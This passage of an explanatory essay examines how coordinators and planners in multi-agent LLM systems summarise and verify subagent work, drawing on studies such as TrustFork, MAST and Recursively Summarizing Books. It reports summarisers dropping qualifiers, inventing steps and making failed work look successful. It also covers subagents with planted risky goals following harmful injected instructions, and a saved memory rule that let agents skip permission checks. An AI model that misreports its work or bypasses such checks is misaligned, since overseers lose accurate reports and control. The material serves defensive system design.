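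The same thing could happen to Alder. If the spreadsheet describes the 2025 volume as provisional, the report may omit that word, and the planner may then treat the figure as final. A program can look for words such as "provisional", "estimated" and "excluding" near a figure in the tool result and check whether they also appear in the report. This check will produce some false alarms, but it takes little compute.

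A summary can also omit the subagent's doubts about its own judgement. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) is named for this loss of uncertainty when one agent hands work to another. Adding a confidence score only partly solves the problem because, as *LProp* (2026) explains, a score doesn't convey the alternatives a later agent would need to revise the conclusion. "70 per cent confident" is much less useful to the planner than "the 2015 figure may be in the old units". However, writing out every alternative would soon use a lot of tokens.

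A summariser may also invent steps that connect the ones it found. For Alder, it might see two volumes and a percentage and write that the subagent "converted the units", because a careful subagent would have done so. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich provide some indirect evidence of this, from a task that involved extraction rather than summarising. They had a model list only the actions that agents said they intended to take. Of 171 listed steps that were checked, 33 (about one in five) were not in the text as intentions. Typically, the model had inferred the step from the description of a fix or taken it from a plan that the agent was only describing.

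There is less direct evidence that summarisers make failed work look better than it was. The drift towards abandoned plans fits this, but it doesn't show how often summarisers report a failed step as successful. A designer can look for reported steps with no matching tool call or passage in the trajectory, and for reports that put steps in a neater order than the log does.

### What repeated summarising removes

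In a system like HiRA, the subagent, the coordinator and the planner may each rewrite a finding in turn. As an illustration, suppose a qualifier such as "provisional" has a 0.8 chance of surviving each rewrite. Its chance of surviving all three is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

so about half of such qualifiers would be lost. The 0.8 is invented, and measured rates vary widely with the type of detail.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) examined this kind of loss, mainly through repeated translation. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested a task closer to agents' reporting. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 passes each. Only 34 per cent of the 26 tracked details remained at the end, and most losses came in the first 20 passes.

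The table gives the measured half-lives, meaning the number of passes after which half the details were lost. The last column is calculated assuming a constant rate of loss.

| Type of detail | Half-life in passes | Share left after three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges and attributed claims | 1 | 13 per cent |
| Percentages, quotations and durations | 1 to 3 | 13 to 50 per cent |
| Dates, vote counts and people's names | 7 to 57 | 74 to 96 per cent |
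| Places, organisations, sums of money and quantities | Over 100 | Over 98 per cent |

On these figures, 0.8 is too optimistic for a hedge. But the article contained only two hedges, and the study used one model and a prompt that invited it to leave things out, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates. The final text kept the names and main figures that make a report look solid, but few of the details needed to judge it.

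Repeated rewriting can also make confident claims sound less certain. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara began with ten texts on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very cautious to extremely confident. After 100 passes, all ten scored close to 4.4 on a 10-point assertiveness scale. A planner reading such texts couldn't tell a guess from a well-supported result, because both would sound moderately sure.

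A balanced text about data privacy also lost much of its disagreement. It began with three viewpoints and a statement that each involved trade-offs. On average, fewer than one of the three viewpoints survived, and 41 per cent of the final texts no longer acknowledged any trade-offs. The model increasingly presented the issue as a framework of principles instead of a disagreement between people. For Alder, a conflict between the newspaper and the water authority might become a remark that estimates depend on several factors.

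Salle and colleagues measured a similar loss in agents at work. They gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet, and counted how many were missing from each successive summary. On average, 0.92 were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The first summary therefore kept 69 per cent of the rules, and the tenth kept 36 per cent. If every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first, the tenth would have kept less than 3 per cent.

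One likely reason is that the average combines very different models. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked 0.51 of the three rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex's lacked 2.73. A single survival rate can be badly wrong for a particular system, so a designer should measure the loss with the models that will write the summaries.

Damage is hard to spot in the final text. People in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study even rated the rewritten texts as more credible and polished. It is more reliable to choose a few details from the original, such as a date, a hedge and a source, and record the rewriting pass at which each one disappears.

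The coordinator can avoid some of the loss by writing each new summary from the original trajectory rather than an earlier summary. It can also copy qualifiers and source names into fields that later agents aren't allowed to rewrite. Storing the original isn't enough. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agents where to find it, none of the agents did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

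## Whether a planner can verify reasoning from a report

Jin and colleagues publish one worked case for HiRA, and in it the planner catches a wrong answer. The question, from GAIA, asks which two members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, have capitals that lie farthest apart. The correct answer was Indonesia and Myanmar when ASEAN had ten members. (Timor-Leste has joined since.)

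The planner first asked for a list of the members and their capitals. The search agent returned ten, with Myanmar's capital spelled "Nay Pyi Taw". The planner then asked for a program that would get each capital's coordinates from Wikipedia, calculate the distance between every pair and return the two countries. The report described a sensible method, with code to fetch the coordinates, a standard formula for distances on a sphere, and a comparison of all the pairs. It gave Indonesia and Vietnam as the answer, but included no coordinates or distances and mentioned no failed lookups.

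The planner questioned this. It recalled rough coordinates for Jakarta and Brunei's capital and began to compare them. The printed trace then omits some text, and after the gap the planner has already concluded that "the first code result was incorrect due to the capital name". It reran the calculation with the spelling "Naypyidaw" and got Indonesia and Myanmar. It then used one subtask to confirm the spelling and another to repeat the calculation, which gave the same answer.

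The trace omits the text where the planner resolved its doubt, so it doesn't show that the report revealed the fault. Nothing in the report on the first calculation points to Myanmar. The planner may have noticed the spelling in the earlier list or estimated the distance to Naypyidaw from memory. Either way, it would have been relying on geography it already knew, which wouldn't help it with a reservoir it had never heard of.

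### The line that would have exposed the error

The formula the program used, the haversine formula, gives the distance between two points on a sphere of radius $R$:

$$d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2} + \cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

Here $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the latitudes, and $\Delta\varphi$ and $\Delta\lambda$ are the differences in latitude and longitude. Jakarta is at about 6.18° S, 106.83° E, Hanoi at 21.03° N, 105.85° E, and Naypyidaw at 19.75° N, 96.12° E. With a radius of 6,371 km, Jakarta is about 3,030 km from Hanoi and 3,110 km from Naypyidaw. The distance for the wrong pair, Jakarta and Hanoi, is less than 3 per cent shorter, so the pair looks plausible on a map.

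If the planner's explanation is right, the lookup for "Nay Pyi Taw" probably failed and the program compared the other nine capitals. One line in the report would then have exposed the error:

> Coordinates found for 9 of 10 capitals; none for Nay Pyi Taw.

A planner can act on that line without knowing any geography. The winning distance would have been much less useful, because 3,030 km looks fine to a reader who doesn't have 3,110 km to compare it with. If Wikipedia had instead returned the wrong coordinates for Myanmar's capital, the count would have been ten out of ten, and a reader could have found the error only by looking at the coordinates.

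The printed parts of the later reports don't give distances either. The planner therefore accepted Indonesia and Myanmar based on an account much like the one it had rejected. The repeated result is some evidence, but the same agent produced both answers from nearly the same instruction.

### When a sound run and a flawed run look the same

Suppose one run of the program finds all ten coordinates and another finds only nine, but both return the same pair because the missing capital does not affect the answer. A coordinator that reports only the method and the conclusion will write the same report for both runs, so the planner cannot tell them apart and must accept both or reject both.

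This is true of any reader. Let $f$ be the coordinator's way of turning a trajectory into a report, and let $\delta$ be the planner's rule for accepting or rejecting one. If a sound trajectory $T_1$ and a flawed trajectory $T_2$ give the same report, then

$$f(T_1) = f(T_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta(f(T_1)) = \delta(f(T_2))$$

Giving the planner a stronger model or a more sceptical prompt changes $\delta$. The planner may then reject more flawed work, but it will also reject the sound work that looks identical in the report. It can tell the two apart only if $f$ changes, meaning the coordinator writes something different.

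*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which every report is accurate but the reader learns nothing. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent should estimate a 50 per cent chance of a match, whatever it has seen. To find out whether the connectors match, the reader needs the agents to report the connector types instead of their estimates.

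A larger version of the test used 60 combinations of orders and products. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while giving a model the underlying specifications produced it in all 60. Two of the three models tested had reported exactly correct probabilities, so for those two the loss came from reporting only probabilities. Probabilities were enough in another task, where three agents each read a separate sensor on one machine. The sensors' errors were independent, so a formula could combine the three estimates without losing information.

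A confidence score may be enough for the planner to judge how far to trust the figure for the Alder reservoir, but it isn't enough for comparing Alder with another reservoir. Two subagents can each report 90 per cent confidence in figures that aren't comparable because one measured from September and the other from April.

A bare pass or fail loses even more information. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) analyses a model in which agents in a chain each add a piece of evidence. In one setting, three pieces move the probability of "yes" up or down by 20, 15 and 10 percentage points. If the agents pass on only a yes or no, the final decision is always the first agent's, even when the other two pieces of evidence together outweigh the first, so it differs from the best decision in a quarter of cases. If they pass on probabilities, the last agent always reaches the best decision.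 A checker that reports only "pass" similarly hides whether the work passed easily or barely.

### The data-processing inequality

Real reports are rarely identical, so a more general rule is useful. The data-processing inequality states that processing a record can't add information about whatever the record describes. A summariser can keep what a trajectory shows about its own soundness, or lose some of it, but a report made only from the trajectory can't show more. Let $F$ be whether the reasoning is flawed, $T$ the trajectory and $R$ the report. Then

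$$I(F; R) \le I(F; T)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to messages between agents. The proof is that someone with the full context could write the same summary and decide from it alone, exactly as its reader would, so the best decision from the full context is at least as good as the best decision from the summary.

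They also compared single agents with several kinds of team on questions that require combining facts from different places, giving each system the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent and a team working in sequence averaged 37.6. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the team averaged 36.4 per cent and the single agent 29.0. At larger budgets, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. These scores measure correct answers rather than detected flaws, so they are only indirect evidence about verification.

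The inequality compares ideal readers, and it assumes that the report comes from the trajectory alone. *PACE* (2026) notes that in practice the argument against multi-agent systems holds only if the reasoning budget is fixed and the single agent doesn't get worse as its context grows. It adds that separate agents can get around the limit when a task needs parallel external tools.

#### A short text can suit a limited reader

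A planner may miss something in a 30,000-token trajectory that it would notice in a paragraph. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a particular observer can compute. Under this definition, processing can create usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for Shannon information. For example, if a model overlooks a footnote about units deep in a spreadsheet, a sentence that points to the footnote makes it usable.

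Chu and Shen's lookup test shows this on a small scale. One agent held a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, and a reader needed one of them. The reader answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases when it received the whole table in a compact code, and in all 25 when the agent learned which entry was needed and sent only that. The reader also answered all 25 correctly from the whole table once it had eight times as many tokens for reasoning.

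Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, looked for the point at which short handoffs become better than one long context. Their agents reconciled a ledger, one transaction per step. They measured how quickly a single agent got worse as its context filled, and how much accuracy was lost when one agent passed a summary to another. From these they predicted that a series of fresh agents, with five steps each, would overtake the single agent at about 10 steps. The fresh agents did better at all three lengths tested, which were 20, 50 and 100 steps. The study covers one model on one task, but the prediction didn't use results from the series of agents, which makes it more convincing.

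So a planner shouldn't necessarily read every trajectory in full. But a short text helps only if it contains what the planner needs. HiRA's prompt asks for the necessary steps, and a failed lookup isn't one, so the summary may omit it.

#### A coordinator can add information of its own

If the coordinator reopens the Alder spreadsheet and recalculates the change, its report is no longer based on the trajectory alone, so the inequality doesn't limit it. The report may contain a fact that the subagent never saw. Anchan and Sen point out that one proof that a central decision maker beats a delegated system assumes no new signals like this, such as tool outputs.

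Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the benefit of new information from the benefit of thinking harder. They write the planner's risk of error as

$$\text{risk} = V(H) + e(H)$$

where $H$ is everything the planner has received. $V(H)$ is the lowest error rate that any reader could achieve with that information, and $e(H)$ is the extra error that the planner adds by using it badly. Rereading a report, or reading it with a better model, can reduce only $e(H)$. To reduce $V(H)$, someone has to consult a source.

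In one experiment, a planner had to find providers for a set of appointments, using short reports on who was available. It made the right decision in 5 of 8 cases, and a reviewer that reread the same reports also got 5 right. A second reviewer, which could open the original records, got all 8 right after an average of 2.25 extra reads. Eight cases is very few, but the researchers also calculated that every decision made from the reports alone was already the best one possible with that information, so more thought could not have helped.

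Ao and colleagues also give an exact condition for when a planner can stop reading. It can be certain of a decision only if that decision would be right in every situation that fits what it has received. For Indonesia and Vietnam, the planner could not rule out that the program had skipped a capital, so it had good reason to keep reading.

A planner can get some of the benefit of opening files by asking the coordinator questions instead. In smaller versions of Chu and Shen's lookup test, with messages limited to 64 tokens, asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, while sending as many entries as would fit gave 74. The advantage disappeared when a compact code let the whole table fit into the message, and a smaller model from another family, Gemma, often failed to send the question. For Alder, a good question would be which unit the 2015 row uses. The coordinator should answer by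 copying the row from the tool result, because an answer from its own summary would only make the report longer.

### How far a clean report should reassure the planner

The value of a report with no visible problems depends on how often flawed work would have produced one too. The following rates are invented. Suppose that 20 per cent of trajectories are flawed and that 5 per cent of sound ones lead to a report that looks suspicious. Let $r$ be the share of flawed trajectories whose reports reveal the flaw, and suppose that the planner notices every flaw revealed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a trajectory is flawed although its report looks clean is

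$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-r)}{0.2\,(1-r) + 0.8 \times 0.95}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 trajectories, first with reports that reveal 30 per cent of flaws and then with reports that reveal 90 per cent.

| | 30 per cent revealed | 90 per cent revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and the report reveals it | 60 | 180 |
| Flawed, but the report looks clean | 140 | 20 |
| Sound, but the report looks suspicious | 40 | 40 |
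| Sound, and the report looks clean | 760 | 760 |
| Share of clean reports that hide a flaw | 15.6 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Chance that eight clean reports are all sound | 26 per cent | 81 per cent |

Reading the weaker reports lowers the planner's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 20 per cent to 15.6 per cent, a small reduction for the effort. If the reports revealed only 5 per cent of flaws, flawed work would look suspicious no more often than sound work, and the estimate would stay at 20 per cent however carefully the planner read.

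The last row assumes that the eight subtasks are independent, so it is $(1-0.156)^8$ for the weaker reports and $(1-0.026)^8$ for the better ones. With the weaker reports, an answer that needs all eight results is therefore more likely than not to rest on a flaw. To be 95 per cent sure of all eight, the planner would need reports that reveal nearly 98 per cent of flaws. In practice, flaws often have a shared cause, such as the same change of units. That makes it more likely that all eight results are sound, but when there are errors, they tend to affect several results together.

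Even 90 per cent is optimistic. In the test by Yeadon and colleagues, the best checker flagged 73 per cent of flawed physics solutions and 4 per cent of sound ones. With those rates, the same formula gives a 6.6 per cent chance that a result that passes the check is flawed, and a 58 per cent chance that all eight are sound. With the average checker's rates, nearly 13 per cent of the results that pass are flawed. A planner that reads a summary is unlikely to do better than the best checker, which read the full solutions, unless the summary includes the results of new tests.

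Flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, so the final answers would be correct more often than these figures suggest. The planner still couldn't tell which answers were correct despite flawed reasoning.

### Layered summaries as a form of oversight

An older and more hopeful argument for layers of summaries comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too large or difficult for them to evaluate directly. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which repeatedly divides such a task into smaller ones until a person can judge each piece. The answers to the small tasks then help the person with the larger one.

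OpenAI tried this on novels, as Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model, from the GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A simple program divided each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two that the model had written. They didn't have to read the book, and Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

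When a book is summarised in layers, the final summary ought to be faithful to the book if each summary is faithful to the text below it. A reader who doubts a fact in the final summary can also trace it down through the layers to the original passage. Both points would apply to a planner that reads reports on other reports.

People compared each summary only with its direct input, which above the lowest layer was a set of other summaries. The top summary can therefore be wrong even if every summary matches its input. Suppose the Alder subagent compares April with September and leaves the months out of its final message. The coordinator's report can match the message and the planner's answer can match the report, so both checks pass without detecting the subagent's mistake.

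Wu and colleagues reported several problems of this kind. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. They also described how a theme that builds across a book, such as growing resentment, can be lost because each sign of it is too minor for any chapter summary to include. A doubt about data quality could be lost from a research project in the same way if it shows up as one small oddity in each of ten subtasks.

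Errors also built up from layer to layer, and summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single step. Over 5 per cent of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its average score was well below that of summaries written by people. The results are weak evidence about current models, many of which can fit a whole novel in their context windows. But the problem of judging each layer only against the one below doesn't depend on window size.

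*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many findings are lost in summarising, based on 600 records of research agents at work. When a search returned only one result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57 per cent of the time. The paper treats this as the chance that a finding survives one round of summarising, so each added layer would lose over 40 per cent of the findings. This probably overstates the loss for a coordinator, because an agent that ignores an irrelevant search result hasn't lost anything.

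He also says that the layers protect the top agent's context. An error in a subagent's context disappears when the subagent finishes, unless its summary passes the error up, but an error in the top agent's context stays there. A single agent handling 100 findings takes in all of them, including any errors, while the top agent in a balanced two-layer system takes in ten summaries. The planner is exposed to fewer errors this way, but it also has less evidence for rejecting the ones that reach it.

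In OpenAI's project, the layers of summaries were a form of oversight because people compared a sample of summaries with their inputs, and anyone with the full set could trace a claim back to the book. A system like HiRA has the layers but lacks both of these features.

### Results that carry their own proof

Some results are easy to verify however the subagent found them. If the planner asks for two factors of 8,051 and the report gives 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer, even if the subagent guessed or reasoned badly. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm a formal proof without any account of how the subagent found it.

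Most research results are only partly like this. A planner can refute the claim that two capitals are the farthest apart by finding one longer distance, but to confirm it, the planner has to rule out every other pair, and ten capitals form 45 pairs. However, a report can include the coordinates of all ten capitals in a couple of hundred tokens, and a program can quickly recalculate every distance from them. The planner then has to trust only the list of capitals and their coordinates.

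| Result | What the report can include | What the planner still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a number | The factors | Nothing |
| A formal proof | The proof and the exact statement it proves | That the statement is the one the user needed |
| The farthest pair of capitals | All ten coordinates | The list of capitals and the coordinates |
| A percentage change | Both values, with their months and units | That the values match the source, and that the source is right |
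| A fact from a web page | The exact quotation and a saved copy of the page | That the page is accurate |
| No contrary evidence | The searches and where the subagent looked | That other searches would have found nothing |
| A judgement, such as which source is more reliable | The stated reasons and the sources compared | That those were the real reasons, and that nothing important is missing |

In the first few rows, the planner checks the result directly and can ignore most of the reasoning. Further down, it depends increasingly on what the subagent did, which the report only describes. For the last two rows, a planner that reads only the report can judge whether it is coherent and plausible, but can't verify the work.

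The planner writes the subtask, so it has some control over which row the result falls into. In the ASEAN case, it told the code agent to find the pair with the greatest distance and "return the two countries in alphabetical order". The agent returned two names. If the planner had also asked for the ten coordinates, the largest distances and the name of any capital without coordinates, a program could have checked the answer, and the planner would probably not have needed to guess what had gone wrong.

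## How planners act on reports and how errors spread

A report with the right evidence is useless if the planner doesn't act on that evidence. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tests whether planners do, using a benchmark called TrustFork. The planner in TrustFork can't inspect or change files. It sees the user's request, a list of four subagents and what they return, so it depends on their reports much as HiRA's planner does.

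In each task, the researchers gave one subagent a hidden risky goal, such as ignoring a danger in the files or following harmful instructions planted there. The other three subagents worked for the user and could contradict the first. The 1,890 tasks came from 30 scenarios with 63 variants each. The variants changed how many subagents the planner had to consult and whether the labels showing each subagent's model were true, false or hidden. The researchers ran every task on 16 systems, which combined eight planner models with three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning the planner had consulted the required number of subagents.

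Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the runs. On a sample of 96, it agreed with human experts 92.7 per cent of the time about whether the planner had acted on a contradicted response. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. This agreement is decent, but not high enough to make small differences between systems reliable.

### Safer reports that don't decide the outcome

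TrustFork's main percentages have different denominators, so they are easy to misread.

| Result | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The planner acted on the risky response although another subagent contradicted it | 72.0 per cent | Runs with such a contradiction, averaged over all 16 systems |
| A safer response was available | 84.0 per cent | OpenCode tasks where the planner consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action |
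| The safer response decided the outcome | 25.0 per cent | The same tasks |

"Acted on" means that the planner adopted the risky subagent's recommendation or let it carry out the work. The 72.0 per cent is an unweighted average of rates that range from 48.0 to 100.0 per cent. Mao and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind each rate, so some rates may rest on few cases. Based on the other two figures, a safer response decided the outcome in about 30 per cent of the tasks where the planner could have used one.

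Among OpenCode tasks with at least one unsafe response, planners adopted unsafe advice in 63.8 per cent when they chose how many subagents to consult, and in 33.5 per cent when they had to consult all four. But the share of tasks in which the risk reached the final state fell by only five percentage points. Consulting all four raised the share of tasks with evidence against the risky response from 16.2 to 35.2 per cent, but it also raised the share with evidence supporting it from 39.0 to 64.5 per cent. Counting how many reports agreed would therefore often have made a planner more confident in the risky response.

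When all four subagents replied and some evidence contradicted a response, the risk reached the final state in 13.4 per cent of tasks if the planner corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5 per cent if it did so afterwards. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1 per cent of cases. A planner that accepts a wrong figure for Alder can still replace it before answering the official, but it can't easily restore a deleted file.

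Final outcomes did not reliably show how well the planner had used its evidence. With Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 as planners, the OpenCode systems did the least harm, yet they acted on contradicted responses most often, at 92.0 and 100.0 per cent respectively.

The labels also influenced planners before they had read anything. The planner obtained the risky response in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the labels correctly showed which subagents came from its own model family, and in 74.6 per cent when the labels were reversed. With Minimax-M3 as planner, hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores (eight measures in each of three harnesses), but harm in the final state rose slightly in two of the harnesses.

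These results show that giving a planner contrary evidence isn't enough to make it change its plan. But they come from tasks with a planted danger, so they don't show how often planners act on a subagent's ordinary mistakes. The planners also read the subagents' own replies, not a coordinator's summaries.

### Checks that have nothing to work on

The harness affected how much evidence the planner received. The planner could see a safer response in 65.6 per cent of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3 per cent under Pi and 20.0 per cent under OpenClaw.

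Mao and colleagues then made the harness refuse any change to the files until the subagent had made a fresh read-only check, again with Minimax-M3 as planner. Six of the eight measures improved under OpenCode and Pi, but six got worse under OpenClaw, where little evidence came back, even though the share of OpenClaw tasks that passed the check rose from 66.9 to 75.6 per cent.

I would be cautious about the improvement too, because the score for harm in the final state hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, it went from 17.6 to 17.3 under OpenCode and from 20.6 to 21.6 under Pi, possibly because any approved read-only operation satisfied the rule. A subagent could read a file, learn nothing relevant to the danger, and go ahead. The average task under OpenCode also took 341 seconds instead of 153.

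In one OpenClaw case, a check failed because a reply was missing. The planner asked one subagent to inspect a software package and another to install it. A rate limit kept the inspection result from reaching the planner. The second subagent installed the package, which contained harmful files, and the planner confirmed only that the files were in the right place. A harness can prevent this by reporting a missing reply as a failed check and blocking any step that depends on that check.

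### How much of multi-agent failure is a failure to check

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of failures than TrustFork, which concentrates on one kind. It presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 types of failure into three groups. To develop it, six experts studied 150 runs of five systems and noted what went wrong without starting from a fixed list. Three of them then labelled 15 runs independently, in rounds of five, and revised the definitions until they agreed well (a kappa of 0.88).

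OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 runs in the dataset, which covers seven systems. On runs that experts had also labelled, its precision was 0.83 and its recall 0.77. So about one in six of the failures it reported did not match the experts' labels, and it missed nearly a quarter of those the experts had found.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2 per cent | Repeating steps (15.7), not recognising when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8) |
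| Misalignment between agents | 32.4 per cent | Actions that don't match the reasoning (13.2), drifting off the task (7.4) |
| Task verification | 23.5 per cent | Incorrect checking (9.1), missing or incomplete checking (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) |

The group totals are sums of the published figures for each failure type, and together they come to about 100 per cent. *MAD*, the public version of the dataset, records a separate yes or no for each type in every run, so one run can have several types of failure. The percentages therefore appear to be shares of all the failures found, so the 23.5 per cent for verification does not mean that verification failed in 23.5 per cent of runs. If stopping too early doesn't count as a failure to check, the verification share drops to 17.3 per cent.

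Ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.9 per cent of the failures. This doesn't conflict with TrustFork's 72.0 per cent, which counts only runs where there was a contradiction to ignore. Some cases may also have gone uncounted. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy built from incorrect runs, acknowledges that it does not capture every problem in correct ones. Such a collection would miss cases where a planner ignores a warning but still gets the right answer.

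Cemri and colleagues found that many checkers did only superficial work, even when their prompts asked for thorough verification. For example, reviewers in a system called ChatDev passed a chess program because the code compiled, although it didn't follow the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall goal, ChatDev's success on a set of programming problems improved by 15.6 per cent. These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the exact figures have probably changed.

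When checking is superficial, an agent can also draw a firm conclusion from another agent's weak evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found anything substantial. A planner makes the same mistake if it treats "Alder lost 18 per cent" as settled just because it appears in a report.

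### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under central coordination. These figures, which often come up in arguments for a central coordinator, are correct, but they don't measure wrong answers, so they don't show that a coordinator removes three quarters of them.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. In the independent design, agents worked in isolation and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, one agent divided the task and collected the results over several rounds, so it was both planner and coordinator.

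Kim and colleagues define two kinds of amplification. The task-level factor compares error rates:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{error rate of the multi-agent system}}{\text{error rate of a single agent}}$$

The multi-agent designs failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. The independent design, for instance, solved 37.0 per cent of tasks on average and the single agent 46.6, so the ratio of their failure rates was $0.630 / 0.534$, or about 1.2. The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level estimates, based on the tokens in each run, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused.

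A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* confirms that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. Suppose that each of $n$ agents makes an error with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that one uncaught error spoils the result. The chance of failure is then

$$1 - (1-p)^n \le np$$

so a team can fail at most $n$ times as often as one agent. The systems in the scaling study had at most four agents.

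The same model is a better guide to what a coordinator could achieve. If the coordinator catches a share $d$ of the errors, $p$ becomes $p(1-d)$. With ten reservoirs and a 5 per cent error rate each, catching 80 per cent of errors cuts the chance of at least one error from 40 per cent to just under 10 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if the coordinator shared some of the subagents' errors.

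In the scaling study, the benefit of central coordination depended mainly on the task. The average score rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent on financial analysis, where agents could research different factors separately. It fell from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent on a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. It hardly changed on web research. The trace-level factor didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for their other measures.

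The study also didn't compare an orchestrator that reads summaries with one that reads full trajectories. Its designs differed in which agents communicated with each other, so the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 isn't evidence that condensing reports, or checking them first, prevents errors.

### One bad entry can reach every later subtask

Sending everything through one coordinator also creates a single point of failure. A bad report on Alder affects one of the planner's ten figures, while a bad entry in the subagents' shared memory can affect every later figure.

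Suppose the coordinator finishes with Alder and saves a note that the spreadsheet gives every volume in million cubic metres. The note is wrong for the years before 2019, when the unit was 0.8 million cubic metres. The next reservoir fell from 400 million cubic metres in 2015 to 360 million, a loss of 10 per cent, but the spreadsheet lists the 2015 volume as 500 in the old unit. The subagent relies on the note, skips the conversion and reports a loss of 28 per cent. The planner then concludes that this reservoir did worse than Alder. The other eight subagents make the same mistake, so their reports look consistent.

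If the wrong note had been there from the start, all ten subagents would have overstated the 2015 volumes by the same factor. Every percentage would have been wrong, but the ranking would still have been correct. The official would have got the right reservoir, and anyone checking only that answer would have missed the error.

A check on the memory has to cover what an entry will lead later agents to do. In one three-session TrustFork case, a subagent saved a rule that let later agents skip certain permission checks. A second subagent verified only the entry's wording and its position in the file. In the last session, both subagents refused a dangerous request, so the final answer was safe, but the rule remained in the memory for the next task.

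The harness can limit the damage by recording which subtasks received each entry. When the planner finds that the note about units is wrong, the harness can delete it and rerun only the nine subtasks that used it. Each entry should also show whether anyone has checked it and keep its evidence link.

A flaw in the coordinator's prompt can affect more reports than an error in any single entry. If the coordinator is prompted to leave out failed attempts, they will be missing from every report. The planner therefore needs a way to read the subagents' trajectories directly. Otherwise, it has to rely on the coordinator to answer questions about what the coordinator left out.

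### When to accept, ask again, reopen or reassign

A planner should choose its next step based on what is wrong with the report. The rules below are my own synthesis, and some rest more on judgement than on evidence.

| What the planner finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Coverage is complete, a program or primary source confirms the answer, and no other report conflicts with it | Accept the result |
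| A detail is missing that the subagent must have seen, such as a month or a unit | Ask the coordinator to copy it from the tool result |
| Two reports conflict, or a report conflicts with the harness's log | Reopen the trajectories at the cited tool results |
| The subagent lacked the right tool, used an unsuitable method, or failed twice for the same reason | Send the subtask to a different subagent |
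| The next action can't be undone | Open the evidence first, even if the report looks clean |
| The planner has no attempts left | Give the answer as unresolved and say what is missing |

Asking the coordinator a follow-up question takes the least work, but it helps only if the answer is already in the subagent's trajectory. If the report on Alder gives "2015" without a month, and the month is in the trajectory, one question settles it. If the subagent never opened the spreadsheet, the planner has to order new work. The planner should also avoid asking "are you sure?", because that gives the coordinator nothing to look up and invites a more confident version of the same report.

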